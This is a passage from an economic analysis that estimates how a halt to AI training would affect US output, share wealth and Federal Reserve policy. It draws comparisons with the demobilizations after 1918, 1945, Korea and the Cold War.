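Henderson instead argues that the economy recovered because the government stopped running it. Wartime agencies had rationed steel, set prices and banned whole product lines. Once they lifted these controls, companies could make what people wanted, and prices could direct workers and materials to where they were needed.

Price controls ended too late to explain the low unemployment of the first winter after the war. Truman let them lapse on June 30, 1946, restored some in July, and abolished nearly all of them in November, when unemployment had already been low for months. Production controls ended much earlier, early enough to have helped. By September 1, 1945, two weeks after the surrender, Ford had announced that it would build more than twice as many cars as its wartime quota allowed. Car makers could restart quickly because they still had the dies for their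 1941 models, which they used until 1948. Strikes and shortages then held output down for months.

Vedder and Gallaway (1991), in *The great depression of 1946*, argue that wages, adjusted for prices and productivity, fell enough to make it worthwhile for employers to hire the people the government had let go. Higgs agrees that the labor market worked well but rejects their calculation because it compares output per worker in a command economy with output per worker in a market economy. If wartime GDP is as unreliable as he says, so is any measure of productivity derived from it.

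Higgs's own explanation is that investors felt safe again. He argues that in the later 1930s they feared the New Deal's more radical officials would tax or regulate away the returns on their investments. Those officials lost influence during the war, and Truman did not bring them back. Investors then put money into long-term projects for the first time in fifteen years.

Moser cites a *Fortune* poll of executives from May 1944 in which more than half expected better prospects after the war than before it, and only 8.5 percent expected worse. Roosevelt remained president for another eleven months, so his death can't explain their optimism. Henderson would answer that the New Dealers had already lost their posts by the end of 1943. That may have helped, but the executives also had worn-out machines to replace and customers with money to spend, and the poll doesn't show how much each contributed.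 Higgs may be right that confidence was necessary, but there is little evidence that it was the decisive cause.

A larger peacetime government doesn't explain much either. Spending by all levels of government was 16 to 19 percent of GDP just after the war, compared with 14 to 16 percent before it, according to the Cato Institute.

Sapir concluded that no single hypothesis explained why the United States avoided a depression, and the timing supports his conclusion. Departures from the labor force, tax cuts and purchases of everyday goods prevented one during the first six months. Investment, exports and, eventually, purchases of new cars did so afterward.

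### Would it work again?

Several of these supports would be missing after an AI halt. An electrician or engineer who loses datacenter work will usually want another job straight away, whereas millions of people in 1945 were ready to stop working for a while or for good. American households in 1945 had also spent four years saving a quarter of their income because the shops were empty, and Europe was waiting to buy American machinery with American loans. Neither condition holds today. The trade balance would improve because companies would import fewer chips, but this would only offset the lost spending on those chips, which had employed few Americans.

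The accounts that credit freer markets also pose a problem for a halt. If Henderson and Higgs are right, the economy recovered because the government stopped telling companies what they could make and investors stopped worrying about what it would do next. A legal ban on large training runs, with inspectors in the datacenters, would increase government control over companies. That might not bother the owner of a furniture factory, but it might worry anyone thinking of investing in another fast-moving technology.

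The best hope for a similar outcome after the AI boom is a recovery in the investment that the boom has displaced. Private investment outside AI has shrunk by 0.7 percent of GDP since 2023–24, even though Furman finds that total business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982. He reports that nonresidential building other than datacenters and power facilities fell 13 percent in a year, adjusted for construction costs. Factory construction fell 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13 percent. Building for the power industry, including oil and gas, rose 6 percent, and some of that was probably for datacenters.

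Furman also describes how datacenter investment could displace other investment. The economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above its target. When datacenters and rising share prices add demand to such an economy, interest rates rise, which hurts housing and other projects that depend on borrowing.

It is uncertain how much of the 0.7 percent would come back. Demand for offices has been weak since the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI, and factory building may be falling partly because an earlier wave of subsidized chip and battery plants is ending. If the AI boom displaced all of the missing investment, the amount that could return would equal just over half of the above-trend spending on AI, which is 1.3 percent of GDP. Between 1945 and 1947, the rise in private investment replaced 43 percent of the fall in government purchases, so on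 this generous assumption the two cases look similar.

The arithmetic is even more favorable after accounting for imports, because the extra AI spending on American production amounts to only about 0.3 percent of GDP. If half of the missing investment returned and companies spent it on American labor and materials, it would roughly replace what domestic suppliers had lost.

Other investment would probably recover more slowly than in 1945. Businesses then had fifteen years of neglected investment to catch up on, while the present shortfall is about two years old. They were also waiting for the government to lift its bans, which it could do almost immediately. A developer who shelved a warehouse because of high interest rates needs cheaper credit, a tenant and a construction crew before starting work. The gap left by falling AI investment would be hardest to fill in the first two quarters.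 During that stage of the 1945–46 demobilization, millions of people left work and did not look for another job.

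## How much output would fall if AI investment stopped?

A halt would reduce American output because datacenter builders and their suppliers would lose sales, and because households that own shares would spend less if share prices fell. The fall in share prices would probably reduce output more. Most economists who have studied a reversal of the AI boom expect slower growth but no recession. However, they usually assume that investors lose enthusiasm or companies run short of money, and a government ban on training could affect output differently.

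### Lost investment

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up what households, businesses, governments and foreign customers buy and subtract imports. When an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, so neither placing the order nor cancelling it changes GDP.

With above-trend AI investment at 1.3 percent of GDP and Furman's import share of 75 percent, the loss of American production if it all stopped would be

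1.3 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.325 percent of GDP,

or about $110 billion a year. After the Korean War, by contrast, American factories had made most of what the military stopped buying, so a defense cut of 1.3 percent of GDP would have removed nearly that much output. The end of the AI boom looked similar in scale to the cuts of 1953 to 1955 when measured by spending, but it is far smaller when measured by lost production.

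How far output would fall depends a lot on which orders companies cancel, because imports make up far less of a building's cost than of a computer's. On the 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced, the $2.2 billion building would involve about $2 billion of American production, while the $5.6 billion of computing equipment would involve only about $0.6 billion. If companies cancelled chips but finished their buildings, GDP would hardly fall at first.

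### Lost share wealth

In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Josh Bivens estimates how much a fall in share prices would reduce household spending. When he wrote, American households owned about $40 trillion of shares, priced at about 40 times companies' earnings. If that ratio fell to 30, slightly above its average for 1989 to 2019, and earnings did not change, households would lose $10 trillion. Bivens uses the standard estimate that people cut their annual spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so spending would fall by $200 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of today's GDP.

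Other estimates of the wealth effect are higher. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn uses 2.7 cents per dollar of wealth, a figure from Bigot and Espic at the Bank of France. They attribute about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025 to gains in share wealth. At 2.7 cents per dollar, a $10 trillion loss would cut spending by $270 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP.

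*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) estimates that people spend 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth, based on a comparison of American localities where people owned different amounts of stock. When the market rose, places with more stock wealth gained jobs in businesses that serve local customers but not in industries that sell to the whole country, as one would expect if local shareholders were spending more. The estimate implies a loss of $320 billion, or nearly 1 percent of GDP.

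Spending may also have become more responsive to share wealth over time, as Mitra and Rapach (2026) find in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*. They project that falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would lead to drops in consumption that are sizable by historical standards. The index has fallen by more than 25 percent five times since the middle of the twentieth century.

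Lost investment plus lost consumption, at 2 to 2.7 cents per dollar, totals 0.9 to 1.1 percent of GDP. Bivens, using older data and rounding up aggressively, reaches a similar total and thinks that losing that much quickly could nearly push the economy into recession.

The total leaves out effects that would make the loss larger or smaller. Workers who lost their jobs would spend less, which would put other people out of work. With a multiplier of 1.4, the value implied by Hagen's 1945 equation, the loss would grow to between 1.3 and 1.6 percent. But some of the spending that households cut would have gone to imports, and the Federal Reserve could lower interest rates.

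### The Federal Reserve's model

Furman accounted for such reactions with FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data. Furman fed in the above-trend investment from mid-2024 onward, then added the accompanying rise in share prices. He assumed the Federal Reserve would follow the model's default rule, which moves interest rates gradually in response to inflation and the gap between actual and sustainable output.

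| Simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Datacenter boom alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 |
| Datacenter boom and share gains, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 |
| Datacenter boom alone, steady at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 |
| Datacenter boom alone, growing by another 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 |

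In the model, a bust is roughly a boom in reverse, only faster. If the boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The economy grew by 2.2 percent in 2025, so it would still be growing after a loss of that size. The last two rows of the table suggest that a halt would reduce output more in 2028 than now, because the boom would be larger by then.

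Furman's result is lower than the simple total partly because the Federal Reserve in the model cuts interest rates as demand weakens. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that a 20 percent rise in share prices would raise the country's total pay by at least 1.7 percent unless monetary policy countered it. If a fall worked the same way, a 25 percent drop in share prices with no response from the Federal Reserve would cut total pay by about 2 percent.

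A bust may not be so gentle. Furman warns that this is one model, "not the definitive truth". The households and businesses in his simulation form expectations from patterns in past data, so they do not react to news about the future. That is a reasonable way to model a gradual slowdown, but if a halt were announced, companies could cancel projects the next day, long before any change appeared in the data.

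A symmetric model also omits damage that occurs only in a bust, such as credit losses. Bivens was reassured that companies were paying for most of the buildout from profits, but this has changed. The economist Jared Bernstein listed heavy borrowing as a new worry in a November conversation that Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*. Bernstein had already told NPR, in an interview republished by KAXE (2025), that there was "no question" that a burst AI bubble could trigger a recession, as earlier bubbles had.

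### Why estimates differ

Several other forecasters reach conclusions close to Furman's. Chinn observes that if a dollar of lost investment and a dollar of lost imports have similar knock-on effects, the end of the building boom would leave GDP nearly unchanged. Chinn does not think the loss of share wealth would be enough to make growth negative, because consumption grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But Chinn remains unsure of the outcome, because a disorderly fall in markets would create uncertainty, which itself reduces spending.

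Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects a pullback in AI investment to reduce American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Stephen Brown, its chief North America economist, argues that datacenters take so long to build that current projects would continue even if companies planned fewer new ones. Neil Shearing, the group's chief economist, expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more than the United States. Brown's argument assumes that demand for AI services stays strong. The argument would be weaker after a halt, because the chips that labs had used for training would compete with new datacenters for customers.

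The rating agency Fitch estimated that information-technology investment directly added 1.4 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2026, Carrier Management reports. This is much larger than Furman's 0.3 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Quarterly growth rates in the United States are normally annualized, meaning they show how much the economy would grow in a year at the same pace. If Fitch followed that convention, its 1.4 points mean the investment raised the level of GDP by only about 0.35 percent that quarter. Fitch also seems to count the investment itself, without deducting imports.

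Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, do make that deduction in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They add up the contributions of software, datacenters, power facilities and computers to growth, then adjust for trade in computers and their parts. In quarters when imports rose sharply, the adjustment offset much of the gross investment. Their method is approximate because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. For example, it counts power lines that serve ordinary factories and leaves out communications equipment, some of which goes into datacenters.

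Even a correct figure for AI's contribution to growth would not show how much growth would be lost without it. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by Furman that information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. Furman did not conclude that the economy would not have grown without the boom, since interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. The same effects would help the economy recover if AI investment stopped. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that the buildout has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to increase headline inflation. Other buyers of those goods would therefore benefit if the buildout ended.

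Van Nieuwerburgh's numbers are larger because they measure planned spending. According to the Brookings Institution's summary of the work, the buildout could require 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, more than the 2.8 percent average used in the comparison with the railroads. With 75 percent of it spent on imports, that investment would support American production worth 0.9 percent of GDP. If a halt cancelled plans on that scale, much of the loss would be growth that never happened, because the projects had not yet been built.

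### One investor's model of a pause

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, has modeled a scenario much closer to a halt, in which an international agency imposes drastic limits on AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would. In the median case, the S&P 500 falls 27.8 percent at once and is still down 17.6 percent a year later.

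| Group of companies | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Semiconductors | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| AI applications | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Companies outside AI | 12.0% | 0.6% |

If households' $40 trillion of shares fell by 27.8 percent, they would lose about $11 trillion. If they cut annual spending by 2 to 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $220 billion to $300 billion, or 0.7 to 0.9 percent of today's GDP. If shares fell by the one-year figure of 17.6 percent instead, spending would fall by 0.4 to 0.6 percent of GDP.

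The result depends heavily on what investors expect. McCluskey assumes that by 2028 they expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040 if governments leave AI alone. In that scenario, AI revenue reaches $200 trillion in 2040, about six times current US GDP. Investors who expect less would have less to lose. When McCluskey makes AI less central to growth and less dependent on new training runs, the fall shrinks to 18.9 percent, and with the opposite assumptions it reaches 35.9 percent.

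Because of this extraordinary growth, interest rates in the model reach 11 percent in 2029 without regulation, but only roughly 7 percent with a pause, and the lower rates support share prices. The ten-year Treasury yield was about 5 percent at the start of December 2026, so a halt now could not lower rates by as much. The smaller drop in rates would deepen the fall in share prices, while more modest growth expectations would reduce it.

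The model's intermediate estimate of the AI sector's loss in value, about $840 trillion, is hard to believe, since the model values the market at $72 trillion before the pause. The final loss is $20 trillion. McCluskey must therefore have scaled down the lost revenue drastically to reach a plausible fall in share prices, so the 27.8 percent figure depends as much on judgment about that scaling as on the revenue forecast. McCluskey admits that some of the assumptions are "fairly arbitrary". The ranking of the sectors seems more reliable than the total, since labs and chipmakers depend most directly on new training.

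### The sell-off of November 2026

Investors worried about limits on AI sold stocks on Thursday, November 5, 2026, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, put the loss at roughly $3 trillion by Thursday afternoon. If American households had borne the entire loss and it had lasted, they would have cut their annual spending by $60 billion to $81 billion, or about 0.2 percent of GDP.

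Some investors feared that the winners would restrict datacenters. Voters had considered 41 ballot measures on slowing datacenter construction and passed most of them. Wednesday's trading fits this explanation well. Vistra, which sells electricity, fell 14 percent, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell 13 percent. Nvidia lost only 3 percent, and shares in some of the largest technology companies rose. Investors who expected fewer new datacenters would expect suppliers to lose orders and companies that already owned datacenters to face less competition.

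The other explanation is that investors doubted AI would earn enough to justify its cost. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) gives this as the main reason for a decline that began in early October, a month before the election. The overall market rose on Wednesday, when the election results were already known. By Thursday, Asian chip shares had slumped and Qualcomm had reported weak sales of smartphone chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that market coverage did not establish that the election was the only cause.

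Both explanations are probably partly right. Doubt about revenue better explains the two-month decline, and fear of construction limits the order in which shares fell. The two worries also reinforce each other, because companies that have borrowed to build need their datacenters to open on time.

At its lowest point the S&P 500 was more than 11 percent below its October record, and Nvidia had lost nearly half its value. By December 1 the index had recovered to within 5.3 percent of the record. Nvidia's shares are a poor measure of fears about AI policy in this period because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left and then returned amid questions about chips reaching China. Shoppers have shown little sign so far of cutting back. Black Friday is a weak test of the wealth effect because it is a single day of discounts, but online spending that day reached a record $13.1 billion, 11.1 percent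 more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

The episode shows that the prospect of limits can move share prices, but those limits were on construction, which would make existing datacenters scarcer. A training halt would have the opposite effect because it would free up computing capacity, so the owners whose shares rose that Wednesday could lose from it.

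### Scaling the estimates to a halt

The table applies the same arithmetic to the three cases of a halt. The falls in investment and share prices are assumptions, and the losses are annual, before any Federal Reserve response or multiplier. Imports make up 75 percent of the lost investment. Households start with $40 trillion of shares and cut spending by 2 to 2.7 cents for each dollar of share value they lose.

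| Case | Fall in AI investment, % of GDP | Lost American production, % of GDP | Fall in share prices | Lost household spending, % of GDP | Total, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paced training | 0–0.3 | 0–0.1 | 0–5% | 0–0.2 | 0–0.2 |
| Training halt | 0.8–1.9 | 0.2–0.5 | 10–30% | 0.2–1.0 | 0.4–1.4 |
| Halt with chip controls | 1.9–2.5 | 0.5–0.6 | 25–35% | 0.6–1.1 | 1.1–1.8 |

The best evidence on how paced training would affect share prices is that the S&P 500 set its record in early October, about three weeks after the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace. Investors either did not think pacing would hurt profits or did not expect it to happen.

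For a training halt, the fall in investment comes from the earlier estimate of how many new chips inference would need. The fall in share prices ranges from about the size of the autumn sell-off to slightly more than McCluskey's median. The strictest case assumes companies might stop buying almost all new equipment until governments could track it. It uses the two milder falls that Mitra and Rapach examined.

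Companies would probably not cut investment by these amounts immediately. Researchers at the Federal Reserve (2025) forecast that datacenter investment would reach an annual rate of $370 billion by mid-2026. They calculated that it would still be about $360 billion in 2027 if developers' new plans dropped to a quarter of their recent pace, because so many projects were already on the way. At twice the recent pace, it would reach $930 billion. The planned projects would soften the effect of a training halt as long as developers finished them. A halt with chip controls might leave developers with buildings they could not equip, which would give them a reason to stop building.

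Share prices could fall before construction slowed, and they account for most of the uncertainty about the effect of a training halt. From the low to the high end of that row, lost production rises by 0.3 percent of GDP and lost household spending by 0.7 percent. Furman told Krugman that even a modest probability of Anthropic "taking over everything in the world" would justify its valuation, which helps explain why prices could fall so far. A credible halt could remove much of that value immediately, even if every existing customer kept paying.

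## How did central banks respond to demobilization, and what could they do now?

The estimates of lost output under each kind of halt leave out any response from the Federal Reserve. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. When the Fed lowers that rate, people and companies can borrow more cheaply to buy houses, cars and machinery, and their purchases can replace some of the spending that a demobilization or a halt removes. The Fed cut its rate after the Korean War and the Cold War. It raised the rate high enough to hurt borrowers after the First World War and barely changed it after the Second.

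| Episode | Policy rate | Consumer price inflation | Real output | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–21 | Discount rate: 4% to 7%, then 4.5% by the end of 1921 | 15.6% in 1920, −10.5% in 1921 | −2.4% to −6.9% in 1921 | 5.2% in 1920, 8.7% to 11.7% in 1921 |
| 1945–47 | Treasury bill yield: 0.38% until mid-1947 | 8.3% in 1946, 14.4% in 1947 | About −12% in 1946 | 1.9% in 1945, 3.9% in 1946 |
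| 1953–54 | Discount rate: 2% to 1.5% | Below 1% a year | About −2.5%, peak to trough | 2.5% to 6.1% |
| 1989–93 | Federal funds rate: about 9.75% to 3% | 5.4% in 1990, 3.0% in 1993 | About −1.4%, peak to trough | 5.0% to 7.8% |

The rows use different policy rates because the Fed changed its methods. The discount rate is what the Fed charges banks that borrow from it, and the federal funds rate, its main target today, is what banks charge each other for overnight loans. Nobody ran a national unemployment survey in 1921, so both figures for that year are later estimates, the lower by the economist Christina Romer and the higher by Stanley Lebergott.

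### A boom and a slump after 1918

The United States had almost no plan for peace in 1918. The War Industries Board, which had directed war production, closed within weeks of the November armistice, and the Army discharged about 2.7 million men by the end of June 1919. A mild recession had ended that March, and a boom followed. Europeans bought American food and goods with loans from the US Treasury, and merchants built up inventories because they expected prices to keep rising.

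Heavy federal spending also continued after the armistice. Outlays peaked at $18.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 1919. They fell to $6.4 billion the next year, and the budget moved from a $13.4 billion deficit to a small surplus.

In 1919 the Fed was five years old and still deferred to the Treasury, which wanted to sell and refinance its war debt cheaply. The Fed therefore kept its discount rate near 4 percent for most of the year. Banks could borrow at that rate and lend at a higher one, so credit grew fast. Then gold began to leave the country and the Fed's reserves neared their legal minimum. The New York Fed raised its rate to 6 percent in January 1920 and 7 percent in June, and held it there until May 1921. Wholesale prices fell by 44 percent in the meantime, so merchants who had borrowed to buy stock were paying 7 percent interest on goods worth far less than before.

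In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Fed for letting the boom continue by raising rates too late, and then for raising them too far and keeping them there after prices had started to collapse. The money supply fell by about 9 percent from its 1920 peak.

Romer's *World War I and the Postwar Depression* (1988) gives supply a much larger role. Her revised figures show output falling by only 2.4 percent in 1921, compared with 6.9 percent in the Commerce Department's older series, while prices fell by 14.8 percent. In the Great Depression, when demand collapsed, output and prices fell by roughly similar percentages. In 1921 prices fell about six times as much as output, so weak demand was probably not the only cause. Romer points to a recovery in the supply of raw materials after the war, since cheaper materials push prices down but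 help factories produce more.

The two accounts are compatible, since Friedman and Schwartz explain why the slump was so hard on debtors, and Romer explains why total output held up as well as it did. Neither explains the slump's timing as well. Business activity peaked in January 1920, the same month as the rise to 6 percent, and higher rates usually take longer to slow the economy. The money supply kept growing until the autumn. The government's enormous spending cut came first and fits the timing better. Unemployment reached 8.7 percent even by Romer's lower estimate, so "mild" fairly describes the slump's effect on national output but not what happened to factory workers.

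### Cheap money after 1945

The Fed entered the next demobilization unable to set monetary policy freely. In 1942 it had agreed to help finance the war by buying Treasury bills at a fixed yield of three-eighths of a percent and keeping long-term government bond yields at or below 2.5 percent. When a central bank promises to buy at a fixed price, sellers decide how much it buys, and so how much money it creates.

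The Treasury wanted the arrangement to continue after the war, so the Fed could neither cut rates to cushion demobilization nor raise them when price controls ended and inflation surged. Inflation provided some of the cushion instead, because prices rose by almost a quarter between 1946 and 1948, and a company that had borrowed at a few percent in 1946 soon owed much less in real terms.

The Money Illusion adds that real hourly wages in manufacturing fell by nearly 10 percent between February 1945 and November 1946, which made workers cheaper to hire. Some of that drop probably reflects the end of overtime pay. The post also notes that inflation rose without new action by the Fed, since bill yields did not move and the monetary base (currency plus banks' reserves) was fairly flat. It attributes the inflation partly to the end of price controls and partly to people spending their money faster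 as they stopped fearing a slump. When inflation ended in 1949, real wages rose and there was a brief recession.

Cheap credit may have helped companies re-equip, but it contributed little to the low unemployment of the first winter, which owed more to departures from the labor force, tax cuts and household spending. The arrangement lasted until March 1951, when inflation during the Korean War led the Fed and the Treasury to end it in an agreement known as the Accord. Since then, the Fed has been much freer to set rates to suit the economy.

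### After Korea and after the Cold War

The cuts of 1953 to 1955 matter most here because they are closest in size to the spending an AI halt might remove. The Fed tightened in early 1953, and the bond market fell sharply that spring. The Fed reversed course in May and June by buying Treasury bills, and in July, the month the recession began, it let banks hold smaller reserves. Bill yields fell from just over 2 percent in June 1953 to about 0.65 percent a year later. Inflation was below 1 percent, so the Fed had little reason not to ease.

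Taxes also fell while defense spending was falling. A wartime increase in income tax and a special tax on high profits both expired on January 1, 1954, as Congress had scheduled, which returned about $5 billion a year to households and companies. That was roughly half of the drop in defense outlays, which fell by about $10 billion between fiscal 1953 and fiscal 1955.

The recession ended in May 1954. Defense spending as a share of GDP had its biggest one-year fall in fiscal 1955, which started in July 1954, so most of that fall came during the recovery. This is the most encouraging fact in the record for anyone worried about a halt, though contractors start laying people off when orders fall, well before government payments fall. Unemployment kept rising until September 1954, more than a year after the Fed began to ease.

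After the Cold War, the Fed had far more room to cut interest rates. It started cutting in June 1989, before the Berlin Wall came down, and lowered the federal funds rate from about 9.75 percent to 3 percent by September 1992. Most of this easing had little to do with defense. Oil prices jumped after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and banks lent less after a wave of savings and loan failures. The recession was short and shallow, but unemployment kept rising until June 1992, fifteen months after output began to recover, and some regions that depended on defense took even longer.

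### How much of the difference did policy make?

Four episodes are too few to show whether rate cuts help after demobilization. The size of the cuts shows no consistent relation to the outcomes. The Fed cut rates by nearly seven percentage points after 1989 and unemployment rose for three years, while in 1946 it didn't cut and unemployment stayed below 4 percent. Central banks also cut most when the economy is weakest, so large cuts and bad outcomes tend to appear together even when the cuts help.

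The most useful comparison is probably between 1919 and 1920. Millions of soldiers came home in 1919 without a plan, and the economy boomed while interest rates were low and federal spending was still high. By the middle of 1920, rates had risen and spending had fallen, and a slump followed. In 1954 the government cut spending again, but interest rates and taxes also fell, and the economy recovered within a year.

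The spending cut after 1918 was about five times as large relative to the economy as the one after Korea, which limits the comparison. Still, the record suggests that a central bank can make a demobilization much worse by keeping money tight for too long. The evidence that it can prevent a slump altogether is weaker.

### The Fed in December 2026

The Fed is now raising rates. Its September increase was the first in three years, as Rugaber (2026) notes in *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation*, and the federal funds rate stands between 3.75 and 4 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) reports that markets expect another quarter-point increase at the December 8–9 meeting and one more in January.

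The Fed aims for 2 percent inflation, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) reports that PCE inflation was 3.8 percent over the year to October, or 3.3 percent without food and energy. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter. The job market is harder to judge, because employers cut more jobs than they added in November but unemployment still fell to 4 percent (Daly, *Weak Jobs Report Unlikely to Derail Fed Rate Hike*, 2026).

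Fed officials now treat AI as one cause of inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September list the buildout's effect on consumer technology prices alongside tariffs and energy costs. Lichtenberg's *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (2026) reports that by late October many officials thought AI demand was "continuing to strain supply", and several saw price pressure spreading to industries with no direct link to datacenters. On November 19, Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson warned that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026).

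A central bank in this position raises rates to reduce spending, but the companies building datacenters barely respond. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, told clients that AI-related demand was "largely beyond the Fed's reach". To offset it, Donovan argued, the Fed would have to push the parts of the economy that do respond close to recession. The burden would fall on people with mortgages and car loans and on small businesses that borrow to meet payroll.

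A halt to AI investment would cut demand in sectors where higher interest rates can't. Memory chips, transformers and electricians would become easier to find, as raw materials did in 1921, and the Fed could avoid raising borrowing costs for homebuyers. If the halt were moderate, the Fed might at first just cancel its planned rate increases.

A halt would not necessarily cure inflation, though. ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that the vast majority of officials worried in October that inflation could persist even if the AI buildout faded and fuel prices kept falling. A halt would also free relatively few American workers and factories, since most AI spending goes to imports.

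### How far could rates fall?

The federal funds rate is about 3.9 percent, so the Fed could cut it by just under four points before reaching zero. It cut by about five points in each of the three recessions between 1990 and 2008. At zero it could still buy bonds to lower long-term rates, as it did after 2008.

Inflation may prove a tighter limit than zero. A simple formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 gives a rough idea of what a typical central bank would do:

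*i* = *r* + *π* + 0.5(*π* − 2) + 0.5*y*

Here *i* is the policy rate, *r* is the real interest rate that would keep the economy in balance, *π* is inflation, and *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. Suppose *r* is 1 percent, near many recent estimates, inflation is 3.3 percent and output is at its sustainable level. The formula then gives

1 + 3.3 + 0.65 + 0 = 4.95 percent,

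about a point above the present rate. The strictest kind of halt might reduce output by as much as 1.8 percent, on the earlier estimate. That would take 0.9 off the formula's answer and leave it at 4.05 percent, still slightly above where the rate is now. A Fed that followed the formula would not cut at all at first.

That could change if inflation fell, since each one-point drop lowers the formula's answer by 1.5 points, or if the balancing rate *r* fell, as it probably would. In the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), Cristina Arellano, an adviser at the bank, says that AI raises this rate in the short and medium run because companies compete for money to invest. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh recalled in August that before and after the 2008 crisis many economists had expected a lasting shortage of good investments (*In Our Time*, 2026). A halt would push the economy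 some way back toward that condition. A 3.9 percent rate would then hold back spending more than it does today, even without any action by the Fed, and some of the Fed's first cuts would only offset that extra restraint.

Officials might notice too late that the boom was ending. They would have spent months explaining why rates had to rise, fuel and tariffs might be keeping inflation at 3 percent, and output data arrive with a delay. In 1920 the Fed raised rates to stop a boom that was already ending, then waited eleven months to cut them. Today's officials have much better data and no gold reserves to protect, and a crash in share prices would be hard to miss. But a halt after two or three more rate increases would still resemble 1920.

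Once interest rate cuts came, housing would probably respond most. Mortgage rates have been above 7 percent in recent months, and ABC News reports that home sales have withered. The Minneapolis Fed finds that weak housing investment has so far offset much of the rise in AI investment, and that lower rates could reverse this. Many of the electricians and crane operators who build datacenters could also build apartments.

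Long-term rates might start to fall before the Fed acted, because much of the heavy borrowing for AI would stop. According to the Federal Reserve, some investors believed in September that this borrowing had helped push up Treasury yields. But homebuilding takes time to recover. After 1953, even with much lower inflation and a Fed that acted early, unemployment took fourteen months to peak.

### What lower rates could not repair

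The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country. If a county loses its largest construction project, a cheaper mortgage in another state does its workers little good unless they move. With national unemployment at 4.5 percent, the Fed could reasonably decide it had done enough, even if unemployment in a few datacenter counties was twice as high.

Lower interest rates add little to the value of specialized equipment with a short life, such as AI chips. An asset that earns $100 a year for five years is worth $410 today at an interest rate of 7 percent and $433 at 5 percent, a gain of less than 6 percent. An apartment building that earns the same amount for 30 years gains 24 percent from the same cut. If a halt reduced chip rental prices by 30 percent, a two-point rate cut would recover only a small part of the loss.

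Lenders who had counted on that rent would be in trouble as well. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, datacenter developers and others involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That figure measures exposure rather than expected losses, and very profitable companies owe much of the money. The Fed can stop a panic from spreading by lending to sound banks that are short of cash, but it can't prevent losses on bad loans.

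The Fed may also not know where the bad loans are. Joao Gomes, a finance professor at the Wharton School, argues that it needs much better data on who is financing the buildout, especially in private markets (Gomes (2026), *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom*). He adds that higher rates could expose hidden borrowing, which is another reason the timing of a halt matters.

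American farming after 1920 is a discouraging precedent. Farmers had borrowed heavily to buy land while wartime wheat sold for more than $2 a bushel, and by 1921 the price had halved. The New York Fed cut its discount rate from 7 percent to 4 percent by mid-1922, and industry recovered quickly, but land prices did not. More than 5,000 banks, most of them small and in farm country, closed by the end of the decade.

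## How were cancelled war contracts and surplus factories settled?

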